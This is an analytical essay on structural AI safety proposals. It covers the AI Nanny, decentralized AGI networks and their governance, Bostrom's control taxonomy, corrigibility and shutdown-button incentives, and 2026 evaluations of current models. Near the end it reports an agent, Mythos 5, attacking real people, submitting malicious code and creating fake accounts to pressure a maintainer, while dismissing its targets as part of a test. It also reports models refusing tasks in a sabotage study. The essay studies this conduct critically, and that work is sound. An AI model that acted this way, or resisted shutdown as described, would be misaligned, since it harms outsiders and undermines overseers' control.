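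Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 300 times as many as INTELLECT-1 and about 40 times as many as Covenant-72B. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the gap with the best current models is probably wider. The main difficulty is that computers on the Internet exchange data far more slowly than chips in the same building. To reduce the delay, developers have each machine work alone for longer and send compressed updates. This has helped a good deal but hasn't produced a frontier model.

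In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI, Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) accept that centralization makes AI more efficient, but they list single points of failure and threats to privacy among its drawbacks. Funding is also concentrated. In *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*, Turner (2026) reports on another non-profit that wants to keep AGI out of the hands of a few corporations. The foundation's $42 million program is equal to about 4 percent of what OpenAI's donors pledged in 2015.

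While this gap lasts, decentralized networks are too weak to do much to restrain the leading companies.

### Voting, stealing and stopping

A network without an owner still needs a way to make decisions. If votes depend on tokens, people can buy control. For example, if one investor holds 10 percent of the tokens and the holders of only a tenth of the rest vote, they cast 9 percent and the investor wins every vote alone. Goertzel concedes that large holders can capture this kind of governance. He wants ASI:Chain to give weight to reputation and to put constitutional limits on what a majority may do, but he calls the problem unsolved.

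Someone could also copy the AGI and remove its good values. Goertzel first answered that a copy would lack the network of users, knowledge and reputations that made the original powerful. He admitted that a state might rebuild enough of that network, and that a weaker copy might still design a biological weapon.

Goertzel proposed a technical defence a little later, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. The hardest part of reasoning for Hyperon is choosing the next step, which it has to learn from long experience. He would divide that learned skill into encrypted shares stored on many machines, so that a thief who broke into one would get only a useless fragment. A method called secure multiparty computation lets the machines work out the next step together without any of them having access to the whole skill.

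Suppose that there are *n* machines and that any *k* of them can run the controller. A thief must then capture *k* machines, and people who want to stop the AGI need

*n* − *k* + 1

of them to refuse. With 100 machines and *k* = 20, the thief needs 20, but stopping the AGI takes 81 refusals. With *k* = 67, the thief needs 67 and 34 refusals are enough. A high threshold therefore makes the AGI both harder to steal and easier to stop. It also lets a third of the operators hold a good system to ransom, so the designers have to decide which danger worries them more.

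Goertzel lists several ways the defence could fail. A group with permission to use the controller could use it for harm. One person could pose as many operators, or watch the network's answers for long enough to train an imitation. A single log file that recorded the whole controller would expose it. The protection would also be weak until the network had built up experience, and this early stage may well fall in the period after human-level AGI that he fears most.

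Correcting a mistake could be harder still. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controlled every copy in use. On a network like ASI:Chain, enough independent operators would have to agree that something was wrong and then install the same fix. Under Goertzel's plan, most of the reasoning would also run outside the protected layer, so parts of the AGI might keep working after the controller stopped. Operators would earn tokens while the AGI ran, so those with the most machines would lose the most income by switching it off.

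## How the proposals compare and where they conflict

Goertzel has at different times recommended an unchallengeable machine ruler and a network of machines that nobody owns. Both are structural proposals, but it is hard to see how they could coexist. Three published classifications help show which proposals are compatible.

### Three classifications

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the control problem into two agency problems, which *Superintelligence 13*, another instalment of the reading group's guide to the book, summarizes. The first, which is familiar, is that a sponsor's employees may not do what the sponsor wants. The second, which is new, is that a developer's AI may not do what the developer wants. Bostrom's two classes of safety method both address the second problem. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do.

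Nick Bostrom described four kinds of capability control. Boxing reduces the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it does better by cooperating. Stunting restricts its abilities or the information it gets. Tripwires are tests that the AI doesn't know about, and the operators shut the AI down if a test shows that it has crossed a set limit.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) explains Bostrom's four kinds of motivation selection. Under direct specification, programmers write the right goals or rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Domesticity gives the AI a motive to confine itself to small, narrow tasks. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out good standards, as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition does. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives,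 such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

Sotala and Yampolskiy made a similar distinction in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey they wrote before Bostrom's book appeared. They divided constraints on an AGI into external ones, which people impose from outside, and internal ones, which its designers build in. They also had a category for societal proposals, such as regulation, bans and funding for safety research.

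Bostrom's distinction between capability control and motivation selection doesn't quite match Sotala and Yampolskiy's distinction between external and internal constraints. For example, designers could make an AGI care so little about the distant future that a long plan to seize power wouldn't be worth the risk of detection. Bostrom counts this as an incentive method, and therefore as capability control, while Sotala and Yampolskiy count it as an internal constraint.

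Turchin and colleagues classified only global solutions, mainly by how many AIs the world ends up with. Their four categories are no advanced AI, one AI that prevents the others, a net of AIs that police one another, and an AI with humans inside it, such as a network of people with brain implants. They considered most of the proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey local, meaning that each makes only one AI safe.

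According to an IEET-published summary of the book, Bostrom thought people would have to apply either kind of method before an AI became superintelligent, since they might be unable to restrain it afterwards. Capability control may also be only temporary. *Superintelligence 13* compares it with slowing AI research, because someone less careful can build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the constrained one. A later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, likewise recommends limiting an AI's options mainly before it becomes superintelligent.

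### Where each proposal belongs

The table sorts the proposals by Bostrom's definitions, though he didn't sort them himself. The last two columns follow the other authors' placements where they gave them.

| Proposal | Capability control or motivation selection | Societal, external or internal | Global solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Both | Internal | One AI |
| Halt by governments | Neither | Societal | No AI |
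| Open development | Neither | Societal | Net of AIs |
| Sousveillance | Neither | Societal | Net of AIs |
| Community of AGIs | Capability control, backed by good motives | External | Net of AIs |
| Link to the global brain | Mostly motivation selection | Societal | Humans inside AI, or one AI |
| Blended human values | Motivation selection | Internal | None (local) |
| Teaching and stable goals | Motivation selection | Internal | None (local) |
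| Slow self-improvement | Both | Internal | None (local) |
| Building AGI sooner | Neither | Societal | None |

The Nanny falls on both sides of Bostrom's distinction between capability control and motivation selection. It is a very strict form of capability control for every other AI on Earth, but nothing oversees the Nanny itself, so its makers have to rely on the goals they gave it. Even its inhibition against raising its own intelligence is a motive, although the effect resembles stunting.

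The Nanny is also hard to classify under the other schemes. Sotala and Yampolskiy classify it as an internal constraint but also mention it under international surveillance, a societal proposal. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of Nanny, from a surveillance system with little intelligence to Goertzel's full design. One intermediate level is a network of narrow AIs, which blurs their distinction between one AI and many.

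Like the Nanny, a community of AGIs depends on two kinds of restraint. The threat of punishment by the others is an incentive method that restrains each member, but only the members' own motives restrain the community as a whole.

Openness and sousveillance fit neither of Bostrom's classes because they mostly address his other agency problem, how to make developers serve the people they work for. Hibbard had made the same point when he called AI designers humanity's agents. Sousveillance could act as a tripwire if what outsiders saw led someone to shut down a machine. But Bostrom's tripwires work only if the AI doesn't know about them, and a public inspection scheme is hard to hide from it.

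Turchin and colleagues list SingularityNET among the "one AI" solutions, which is their oddest placement. They treat it as a medium, like a market, that spreads everywhere and improves as a whole but has no goals of its own. They describe one version of the global brain in similar terms. They also warn that such a medium develops without regard for human values, and that markets can destroy traditional cultures more effectively than weapons do. Goertzel would presumably place his network among the nets of AIs, but Turchin and colleagues' description fits a marketplace of separate services fairly well.

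### What Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded

Sotala listed MIRI as his affiliation, so the survey doesn't come from a neutral party, though he and Yampolskiy thanked Goertzel, Hibbard and Omohundro for comments. Sotala and Yampolskiy judge the structural proposals fairly mildly.

They thought the Nanny "seems to have promise" but couldn't tell whether anyone could make it work. It would need goals precise enough that it could stop other AGIs without harming human interests. They were unsure how much easier such goals would be to define than those of an AGI that acts freely.

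They thought a community of AGIs might detect and stop a takeoff better than humans could. But it gives no protection if most of its members are flawed, so they regarded it as a way to implement internal constraints rather than as an independent proposal. They also pointed out that whether a takeoff is hard depends on the observer. Even a network a hundred times more intelligent than an all-human one might meet an AGI that could overcome it.

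They listed openness among the ways to encourage research into safe AGI but did not judge it separately. They noted that Goertzel and Pitt offered it instead of regulation, while Hibbard did not. On sousveillance, they doubted that the public would accept mass surveillance for the sake of AGI alone. But if surveillance or sousveillance became common for other reasons, people might be able to use it to police AGI.

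Heylighen argued that the global brain makes the usual fears about AGI misplaced. One objection is that a poorly controlled AGI might come to make up most of the global brain and then do things that the humans in it opposed.

For the medium term, their own recommendations were regulation and enhancing human abilities, especially by uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. They also favoured confinement, "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and "motivational weaknesses" that make an AGI easier to control. For the long term, they thought value learning, in which an AGI works out what people want, would be the most reliable approach if anyone could make it work, and that a human-like mind might be easier to build but less reliable. They also recommended attempting formal proofs of safety, because they saw no other way to reach high confidence, and named funding for research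 into safe AGI as the primary solution.

The parts of Goertzel and Pitt's list that fit this ranking are the least structural ones. Blended volition is related to value learning, the six kinds of memory are meant to produce something like human morality, and slow self-improvement is a motivational weakness. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that slow self-improvement would last, since a machine reluctant to improve itself might build a copy without the reluctance. They shortlisted neither the Nanny nor the community.

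Turchin and colleagues looked for global solutions and ranked the proposals differently. They rejected a halt as ineffective, and as unethical because of the benefits people would lose. A Nanny would probably preserve civilization much as it is while adding benefits such as cures for diseases, but they thought the world lacked the coordination to build one. They preferred measures that one organization can start and others can adopt, such as selling safety tools to AI developers or building Drexler's collection of specialized AI services. Several of these measures are supposed to lead to "AI police", a kind of Nanny that develops through the market.

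### One ruler or many equals

A Nanny has to be stronger than all its possible opponents together, while a community of AGIs works only if no member is stronger than the rest together, so the two proposals are incompatible. If we could measure each party's share of the world's power, the Nanny would need more than half, and every member of the community would have to stay below half. Real power is much harder to add up, but a more realistic measure wouldn't remove the conflict.

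The arguments for the two proposals also conflict. Goertzel thought the Nanny would avoid Omohundro's basic AI drives because it would have no equals to compete with. If he was right, a community of AGIs looks more dangerous, because its members would be equals. But if Muehlhauser was right that the drives don't depend on competition, Goertzel's argument gives no reason to think either the Nanny or the community would avoid them.

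Moving from many powers to one could also start a war. Turchin and colleagues pointed out that if an American AI stopped China from building its own, international law might treat this as an act of war. A country that expected to be stopped this way could strike before the AI was ready. They compared the project to a Doomsday bomb able to kill all of humanity. The strategist Herman Kahn thought building such a bomb could be more provocative than launching a nuclear attack. The danger is greatest for a Nanny that one country installs without permission, and sousveillance would increase it because rivals could see the AI being developed.

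In a community of AIs, no member has to conquer the others, but the members may not stay equal. Turchin and colleagues call the stable version a "multipolar singleton", where constant negotiation among AIs with different values produces a single world order. They wanted the values to differ so that one mistake in defining a goal wouldn't determine the whole outcome. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the members to have roughly similar ethics, which makes agreement easier but a shared mistake more damaging.

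### Open code and open inspection

Open development suits a community of AGIs much better than an AI Nanny. Teams that share their work will probably build AGIs of similar ability, which the AGIs need to be able to police one another. The Nanny's builders need to stay well ahead of their rivals, and any code they publish helps those rivals.

Turchin and colleagues argued that an open net of teams would also stay ahead of any team outside it, because outsiders wouldn't get the members' results. They acknowledged that a secret team could use whatever the net published, so this advantage depends on how much the net makes public. Their net is therefore safer if it shares results only among its members, whereas Goertzel and Pitt wanted a project that anyone could copy.

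Openness supports sousveillance because it makes secrecy conspicuous. Turchin and colleagues gave the example of German scientists who stopped publishing on uranium in 1939. In a better-known case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. This kind of detection works only in a field where people normally publish, and the leading AI companies already withhold so much that a new gap in their publications would reveal little.

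Inspection could also speed up a race. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom and others that found competing teams are safer when they don't know one another's capabilities, or even their own. A team that learns it is slightly behind may skip a safety test to catch up. That is a reason to give test results to inspectors but not competitors.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Carl Shulman's proposal for machine inspectors that could see everything but report only treaty violations. This would protect state and trade secrets. But the public would have to trust the inspectors' reports, whereas sousveillance is supposed to let people see for themselves.

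Sousveillance conflicts most directly with the Nanny, because Goertzel's design lets it watch everyone but gives nobody a way to watch it. The Nanny's makers could provide one by publishing its records. This would make the majority-opposition goal more useful, since people would find out about actions they might object to. But live records would also show criminals where the Nanny wasn't looking. Delaying publication by a few months would reduce that problem, but people would also discover the Nanny's mistakes that much later.

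### Hurrying towards a delay

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to develop advanced AGI sooner, but they also considered a Nanny, a mildly superhuman machine meant to hold AGI back. The two ideas are compatible only if people should hurry to build the Nanny and then stop, but hurrying also helps the Nanny's rivals.

Suppose an ordinary AGI is ten years away and a Nanny is fourteen. If better tools double everyone's pace, the AGI arrives in five years and the Nanny in seven. The dangerous gap shrinks from four years to two, but the team with the ordinary AGI also works twice as fast during the gap, so it makes just as much progress before the Nanny can intervene. The Nanny's builders benefit only from improvements they keep to themselves, which open development rules out.

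Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed the advice to start early under "differential technological progress", which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. They found that people didn't know which technologies reduced risk and which increased it. Wanting more time for ethics can lead to opposite advice about AGI. One can argue that developing it is dangerous until philosophers have solved certain problems, or that people should invest in it while primitive tools keep progress slow.

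### Combinations that hold together

A community could do the Nanny's job collectively. Turchin and colleagues thought an open net of AIs might develop into a Nanny with many separate parts. No member would dominate the others, but together they would be stronger than everyone outside. If the group holds a share *S* of the world's power and one member with share *s* defects, the loyal members are still stronger than the defector and all the outsiders combined when

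*S* − *s* > 1/2.

Nine equal members would together need a little over 56 percent of the world's power, and three would need more than 75 percent. This arrangement resolves the conflict between monopoly and parity, but most of the leading AI powers would have to join.

The guardian could also be less aggressive. Turchin and colleagues credit Daniel Dewey with the distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from existing, and a reactive one, which only limits the harm they can do. A reactive guardian allows open projects and a community of weaker AGIs. But it still has to be strong enough to win in an emergency, and it would have less warning than a Nanny that stopped every rival early.

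Hibbard's combination of open source and regulation is consistent as long as powerful AI needs large, visible data centers, because governments can then restrict the hardware without restricting the code. Inspection and sharing safety research both fit well with this approach. If small computers ever become sufficient for powerful AI, published code will undermine regulation.

Linking AGI to the global brain complements any measure that keeps AGI from advancing too quickly for people to take part. Turchin and colleagues adopted Bostrom's worry about a "second transition", when a more powerful AI appears inside a system of humans and machines and no longer needs the humans. They concluded that any such system would need AI police. People who want to stay involved therefore have a reason to support a Nanny, a community or a government limit as well.

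Open code, sousveillance and a community of AGIs also form a consistent package, close to what Goertzel is now trying to build. Shared code keeps the members roughly equal, and public inspection helps them notice a defector. But the package needs a slow takeoff, because nobody in it could stop a rival that suddenly got far ahead.

Someone who expects a fast takeoff could more consistently support a closed Nanny project run jointly by the major governments. That would mean giving up open code, at least until the Nanny was running. Each government could still send its own experts to check the software for a hidden override.

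## Whether these schemes need Friendly AI to be solved first

Goertzel and his allies offered structural proposals partly because nobody knew how to guarantee a machine's goals. But in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suspected that the AI Nanny was "FAI-complete", or nearly so. An FAI-complete system is one that nobody can build safely without solving all the problems of building Friendly AI. The term is modeled on "AI-complete", which researchers use for a task that nobody can automate without solving the whole of AI.

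### The argument in steps

Muehlhauser and Salamon made the argument briefly. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. A Nanny powerful enough to police the world will do enormous damage if it pursues the wrong goals.
2. It will pursue the wrong goals unless its makers specify the right ones precisely.
3. A machine well above the human level will modify itself, so its goals must also stay stable through every modification.
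4. Precise goals and stability under self-modification are the central problems of Friendly AI.
5. Anyone who can build a safe Nanny has therefore solved most or all of Friendly AI.

If this is right, people could build a safe Nanny only when they no longer needed one. Goertzel would also be wrong that a Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that reliably produces a good Singularity, which is a premise of his case.

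The LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports the conclusion that building a Nanny AI requires solving "most, if not all" of the problems of Friendly AI. The difference between most and all could be important, because a Nanny has to keep order for a limited time, whereas a Friendly superintelligence may settle humanity's future for good. Someone might know how to specify goals for keeping order and still have no idea what the long-term future should look like. In that case, the extra time a Nanny provides would be well worth having.

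Goertzel had already responded to a stronger objection, that a Nanny is *harder* to build than a self-improving AGI that stays Friendly. He called this "wholly implausible", and he was surely right, since a Friendly superintelligence could presumably do a Nanny's job if people asked it to. But that doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Salamon, who claimed only that the two tasks were about equally hard.

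### A machine with no wish to be smarter

In March 2012, Goertzel argued with Muehlhauser about self-modification, complaining that the paper dismissed his idea too quickly and without explaining why. A machine that never rewrites itself doesn't need goals that survive rewriting, and Goertzel thought people could probably build a Nanny significantly more intelligent than themselves without giving it an architecture meant for radical self-modification.

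Muehlhauser agreed that the idea deserved several papers. But he tended to accept Omohundro's view that advanced AIs, like humans, will want to improve themselves because this makes them better at achieving their final goals.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser were partly addressing different questions. Goertzel was describing what designers would build the machine to do, while Muehlhauser was describing what the machine would then want. When Muehlhauser later said that a superhuman AGI would get around hard-wired rules, he was thinking of rules that obstruct its goals. His objection is a good one against such rules, but it is weaker against the Nanny's inhibition, which is itself one of the Nanny's goals. If the machine really wants to stay as it is, it has no reason to evade the inhibition.

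The trouble is in defining what counts as staying as it is. Goertzel's Nanny has an inhibition against *rapidly* modifying its general intelligence, but it might rent more computers, design a cleverer assistant or change slowly. A machine that improved by 2 percent a year would hardly be modifying itself rapidly, yet after 200 years its ability would have grown by a factor of

1.02²⁰⁰,

or about 52. To prevent this, its makers would need a precise account of which changes it should avoid. Goertzel's reply therefore turns much of the stability problem back into a problem of specifying goals.

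Some of the stability problem remains even if nobody changes the code. The Nanny has to keep learning about a changing world, and its goals could come to mean something quite different even if their wording stays the same. Goertzel hoped to make several copies of himself after the 200 years, some fused with powerful AI minds. If people learned to copy minds earlier, while the Nanny still ruled, it would have to decide whether a copy counts as a human, and whether a thousand copies count as a thousand humans.

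### What would settle the dispute over drives

Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to Omohundro's drives in April, when they discussed Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Goertzel accepted that these aims would be useful. He thought it followed that agents produced by something like natural selection would pursue them, but not that agents carefully designed by engineers would. He also pointed out that "a wide range" of goals is much less than nearly all goals.

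Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems work out plans instead of following fixed rules, and a good planner will choose whatever means help it reach its goals. He seems right about planners in general. A navigation program, for example, doesn't need an evolutionary history to send a car to a petrol station. But Goertzel could answer that he meant to give the Nanny unusual goals, including a goal of avoiding the usual means.

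The dispute is therefore whether engineers can build in a limit that holds even when the machine could achieve more by breaking it. Researchers could test this by giving planning systems an explicit limit, setting tasks that would be easier if they broke it, and seeing whether breaches become rarer or more common as the systems become more capable. If carefully designed systems with no rivals kept breaking their limits, Goertzel's evolutionary explanation would look wrong. If the limits held even in very capable systems, Muehlhauser would have less reason to think a Nanny must improve itself.

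Goertzel's distinction between selected and engineered minds is also less reassuring than it was in 2012. Developers now train the leading models by repeatedly strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. This is closer to selection than to the careful engineering he had in mind, so the drives could appear in these models even on his account.

Neither Goertzel nor Muehlhauser claimed to have a proof. Goertzel had long complained about what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to destroy humanity. Muehlhauser admitted that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably be destructive.

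He also observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while banning someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This describes politics accurately, but it is a poor rule for a project whose failure could kill people who never agreed to it.

### One goal taken literally

The demand for precise goals is easier to judge with an example. One of the Nanny's goals is a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". Imagine that the Nanny is considering whether to close a vaccine laboratory, because someone could use the same equipment to make a plague. To obey this goal, it has to do four things:

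- predict what will happen if it closes the laboratory, and if it doesn't
- decide how much people would know about the closure and the reasons for it
- predict how billions of people would react, most of whom have never heard of the laboratory
- decide what counts as opposition, and how large a strong majority is

A machine much more intelligent than people might make the predictions well. The decisions are harder because they depend on values, and no amount of data settles them. Let *q*(*I*) be the share of humans who would oppose the closure if they had information *I*, and let *m* be the share that makes a strong majority. The inhibition applies when

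*q*(*I*) > *m*.

With *m* at two thirds, the outcome could depend on *I* alone. Perhaps 80 percent of people would object if they knew only that the Nanny was closing a vaccine laboratory, but only 30 percent would if they also knew that it estimated a 1 in 50 chance of a plague. Goertzel's wording mentions only knowledge of the action, which suggests that the 80 percent figure would apply. He probably meant people to know the reasons too, since otherwise the Nanny could do very little. But a machine that chooses *I* for itself can often find a version of the facts under which its plan is allowed.

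The AGI could avoid some of the guesswork by asking people. A referendum might work for large decisions that can wait, but not for a surprise raid, because the vote would reveal the plan. Voters would also get most of their information from the AGI seeking their approval.

Goertzel's goal comes fairly close to extrapolating human wishes. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, as Goertzel and Pitt quote it, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Goertzel's goal assumes only that they know more, and only about one action at a time. LessWrong's list of the Nanny's goals refers to humanity's "extrapolated desires". Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could program Yudkowsky's proposal in a compellingly right way, because choosing among its many possible versions would take subtle human judgement. Choosing *I* takes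 the same kind of judgement.

The Nanny's task is still easier than Yudkowsky's, because it has to predict people as they are, not work out what wiser people would be like. The goal is also only a veto, so it doesn't have to supply the Nanny's other aims. When in doubt, a cautious Nanny could leave the laboratory open, though it might then fail to stop the plague. For this goal, the makers would have to settle some, but by no means all, of the questions that Friendly AI raises.

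Precise specification also looks less necessary than it did in 2012, when both sides mostly imagined programmers writing goals into a machine. Language models have since learned a good deal about what people object to from human writing, without anyone having to define it. This makes the Nanny's predictions more feasible, but a machine that can predict objections doesn't necessarily have the goal of avoiding them.

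### The least that each scheme assumes

Muehlhauser and Salamon directed their argument at Nanny AI, but the other proposals also depend on the machines' goals. The table lists the minimum requirement those goals must meet for each proposal to work, and how many machines must meet it.

| Proposal | What the machines must want | How many must want it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | To protect people and give up power when the time comes | The Nanny itself |
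| Open development | To do what their users ask | Enough to overpower the rest |
| Sousveillance | Nothing in particular while people can understand what they see, and honest reporting after that | Any AI that people rely on to inspect the others |
| Community of AGIs | To benefit people and correct members that don't | Members with most of the power |
| Link to the global brain | To keep consulting people | Every AGI that could get far ahead without them |
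| Halt by governments | Nothing | None |

Open development depends little on an AI's character, since an obedient AI needn't have good values of its own. The danger is that its owner may be bad. Goertzel and Pitt mention the argument that a moderately advanced AGI controlled by immoral people may be a greater risk than a highly advanced one that goes wrong by itself. But as Scott Alexander objected in OpenAI's case, even a decent owner is little help if nobody knows how to make an AGI obey.

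Sousveillance can work even on a machine with terrible goals, as long as the machine is too weak to hide them or resist. Once people need an AI to interpret the evidence, that AI has to be honest. One honest AI might be enough if people can tell which one it is.

A community of AGIs requires much more, because its members need the same concern for humans that Friendly AI was meant to have. Without it, they will just keep order among themselves. The community can still work if some members lack it, but its designers have to know how to make a machine that cares about people.

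Linking AGIs to the global brain depends on the built-in motivation to consult others that Goertzel and Pitt wanted. Here it isn't enough for a majority of AGIs to keep this motivation, because a single one that loses it may outpace all those that kept it. The motivation also has to survive the self-modification it is supposed to slow down, so the stability problem arises here too.

A halt to AGI development is the only one of these schemes that assumes nothing about the motives of AGIs, because no AGIs would exist. It has this advantage only while the halt lasts.

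### Three meanings of "needs Friendly AI"

The charge that a scheme needs Friendly AI is ambiguous. It could mean that the scheme needs full Friendly AI, with goals that benefit humans and remain stable through unlimited self-improvement. A permanent Nanny comes close to needing this, and so does a community whose members become superintelligent. Goertzel's 200-year Nanny also needs somebody to build a Friendly AI eventually, because it must hand the world over to a more intelligent machine. But that machine can be built after the Nanny. Goertzel's proposal was largely about doing the work in a different order, so he has a good reply to this version of the charge.

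At the other extreme, a halt needs no good motivation in machines at all, and neither does inspection while AI is weak enough for people to switch off. Goertzel would have extended this further. His "Interdependency Thesis" was that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in practice, so a superintelligence is very unlikely to have a stupid goal. He was replying to Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, which Goertzel thought might be true in principle but unimportant in practice.

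Goertzel criticized Bostrom for giving no evidence, but he gave none himself about which goals go with which levels of intelligence. A goal can also be intelligent by his standards and still be bad for people. Replacing humanity with something more interesting is a less silly goal than filling the universe with images of Mickey Mouse, but either would kill everyone.

Between these extremes, a scheme might need machines with some weaker property that keeps mistakes repairable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't asking for provable alignment or a perfect match with human values. He would accept an AGI that carried out one sufficiently important task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nobody knew how to achieve even that, but it is much less demanding than his 2001 standard for Friendly AI.

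### Machines that accept correction

The best-developed weaker property is "corrigibility", a willingness to let people correct a machine or shut it down. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed it in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible machine should cooperate even when its goals give it a reason to resist. It should also avoid deceiving its makers, help keep its safety measures working and make sure any machines it builds are corrigible too.

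Soares and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to design even a shutdown button that a machine has no reason to interfere with. A machine might get one set of rewards for doing its work and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. If it expects more reward from working, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects more from shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into doing so. Designers can add a correction that makes the two equally attractive. The machine then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. None of the methods the researchers examined met all their requirements, and Yudkowsky reported in 2022 that MIRI still hadn't found a coherent formula for a machine that would let people shut it down.

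*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, offers a more hopeful approach, in which the machine is designed to serve its user but is uncertain what the user wants. Suppose a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. If the machine acts immediately, the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If it first lets a user with perfect judgement switch it off in the bad case, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the machine has a good reason to leave the switch alone.

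Real users make mistakes. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*,

which falls below 4 when *e* is more than a third. Goertzel imagined a Nanny as far above humans as humans are above apes, so people might do little better than guess when they judged its plans. With *e* at one half, waiting is worth only 2, and the machine would serve its users better, as far as it could tell, by ignoring them. This kind of correction therefore works worst on the machines that most need it. It also assumes that the machine is already trying to give people what they want, which is a large part of Friendly AI.

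Paul Christiano was more optimistic in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He argued that a roughly corrigible machine will help people make it more so, as a ball anywhere near the bottom of a bowl rolls towards the middle. If he's right, designers only have to get fairly close, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument requires more precise goals than necessary. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with effective planning in any mind, so a small error is more likely to grow. Nobody has settled this for machines well above human level.

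Narrowing a machine's task also makes the machine easier to correct, because people can check its work and it has less reason to look for other ways to influence the world. This doesn't help much with the Nanny, because supervising everyone is a broad task.

Goertzel's design is slightly corrigible. The Nanny must be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals, but it can disagree and carry on. A truly corrigible Nanny would have to stop when told to, so some person or committee would need the authority to tell it. They would openly hold the override that Goertzel's critics feared the Nanny's makers would hide. This would replace part of the problem of the Nanny's goals with the problem of its owners' goals, which is probably still an improvement, because people have long experience of restraining committees and none of restraining superhuman machines.

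### Evidence from current models

Developers have trained today's models to follow people's intentions using examples and feedback, without a formal theory of human values, and this often works. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The study, done for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, found no confirmed sabotage. Two of Anthropic's models often refused tasks, which is a nuisance, but people can see an open refusal and respond to it.

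A more serious failure came in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing models' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to 43 runs of its model Mythos 5, which apparently leaves only one in the other 79 runs.

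UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, although nobody had told it to attack outsiders. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

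In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

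This matters for the Nanny's inhibition against actions that most people would oppose. Mythos 5 could often recognize the harm and still went ahead. A Nanny with the same habit might correctly predict that a strong majority would object to its plan, then find a bad reason to dismiss the objection.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It found that such reasoning had become less common in its released models over time, and tentatively credited changes in training. This is encouraging, but it is hard for a developer to show that it has fixed a failure it can't fully explain.

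These results fit the middle position best. Models can behave well most of the time without a formal theory of value, so Muehlhauser and Salamon probably asked for too much precision. But a Nanny would have to be far more reliable than that. If it made 10,000 important decisions a day and got one in a million seriously wrong, it would make between three and four serious mistakes a year, and about 730 in 200 years. People might accept that record if they could reverse the mistakes.

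AISI was able to contain the July incident within roughly an hour of discovering it because the agents were running on its own research systems. Goertzel's Nanny would control the robots, the factories and the surveillance network, so people could contain it only if it let them.
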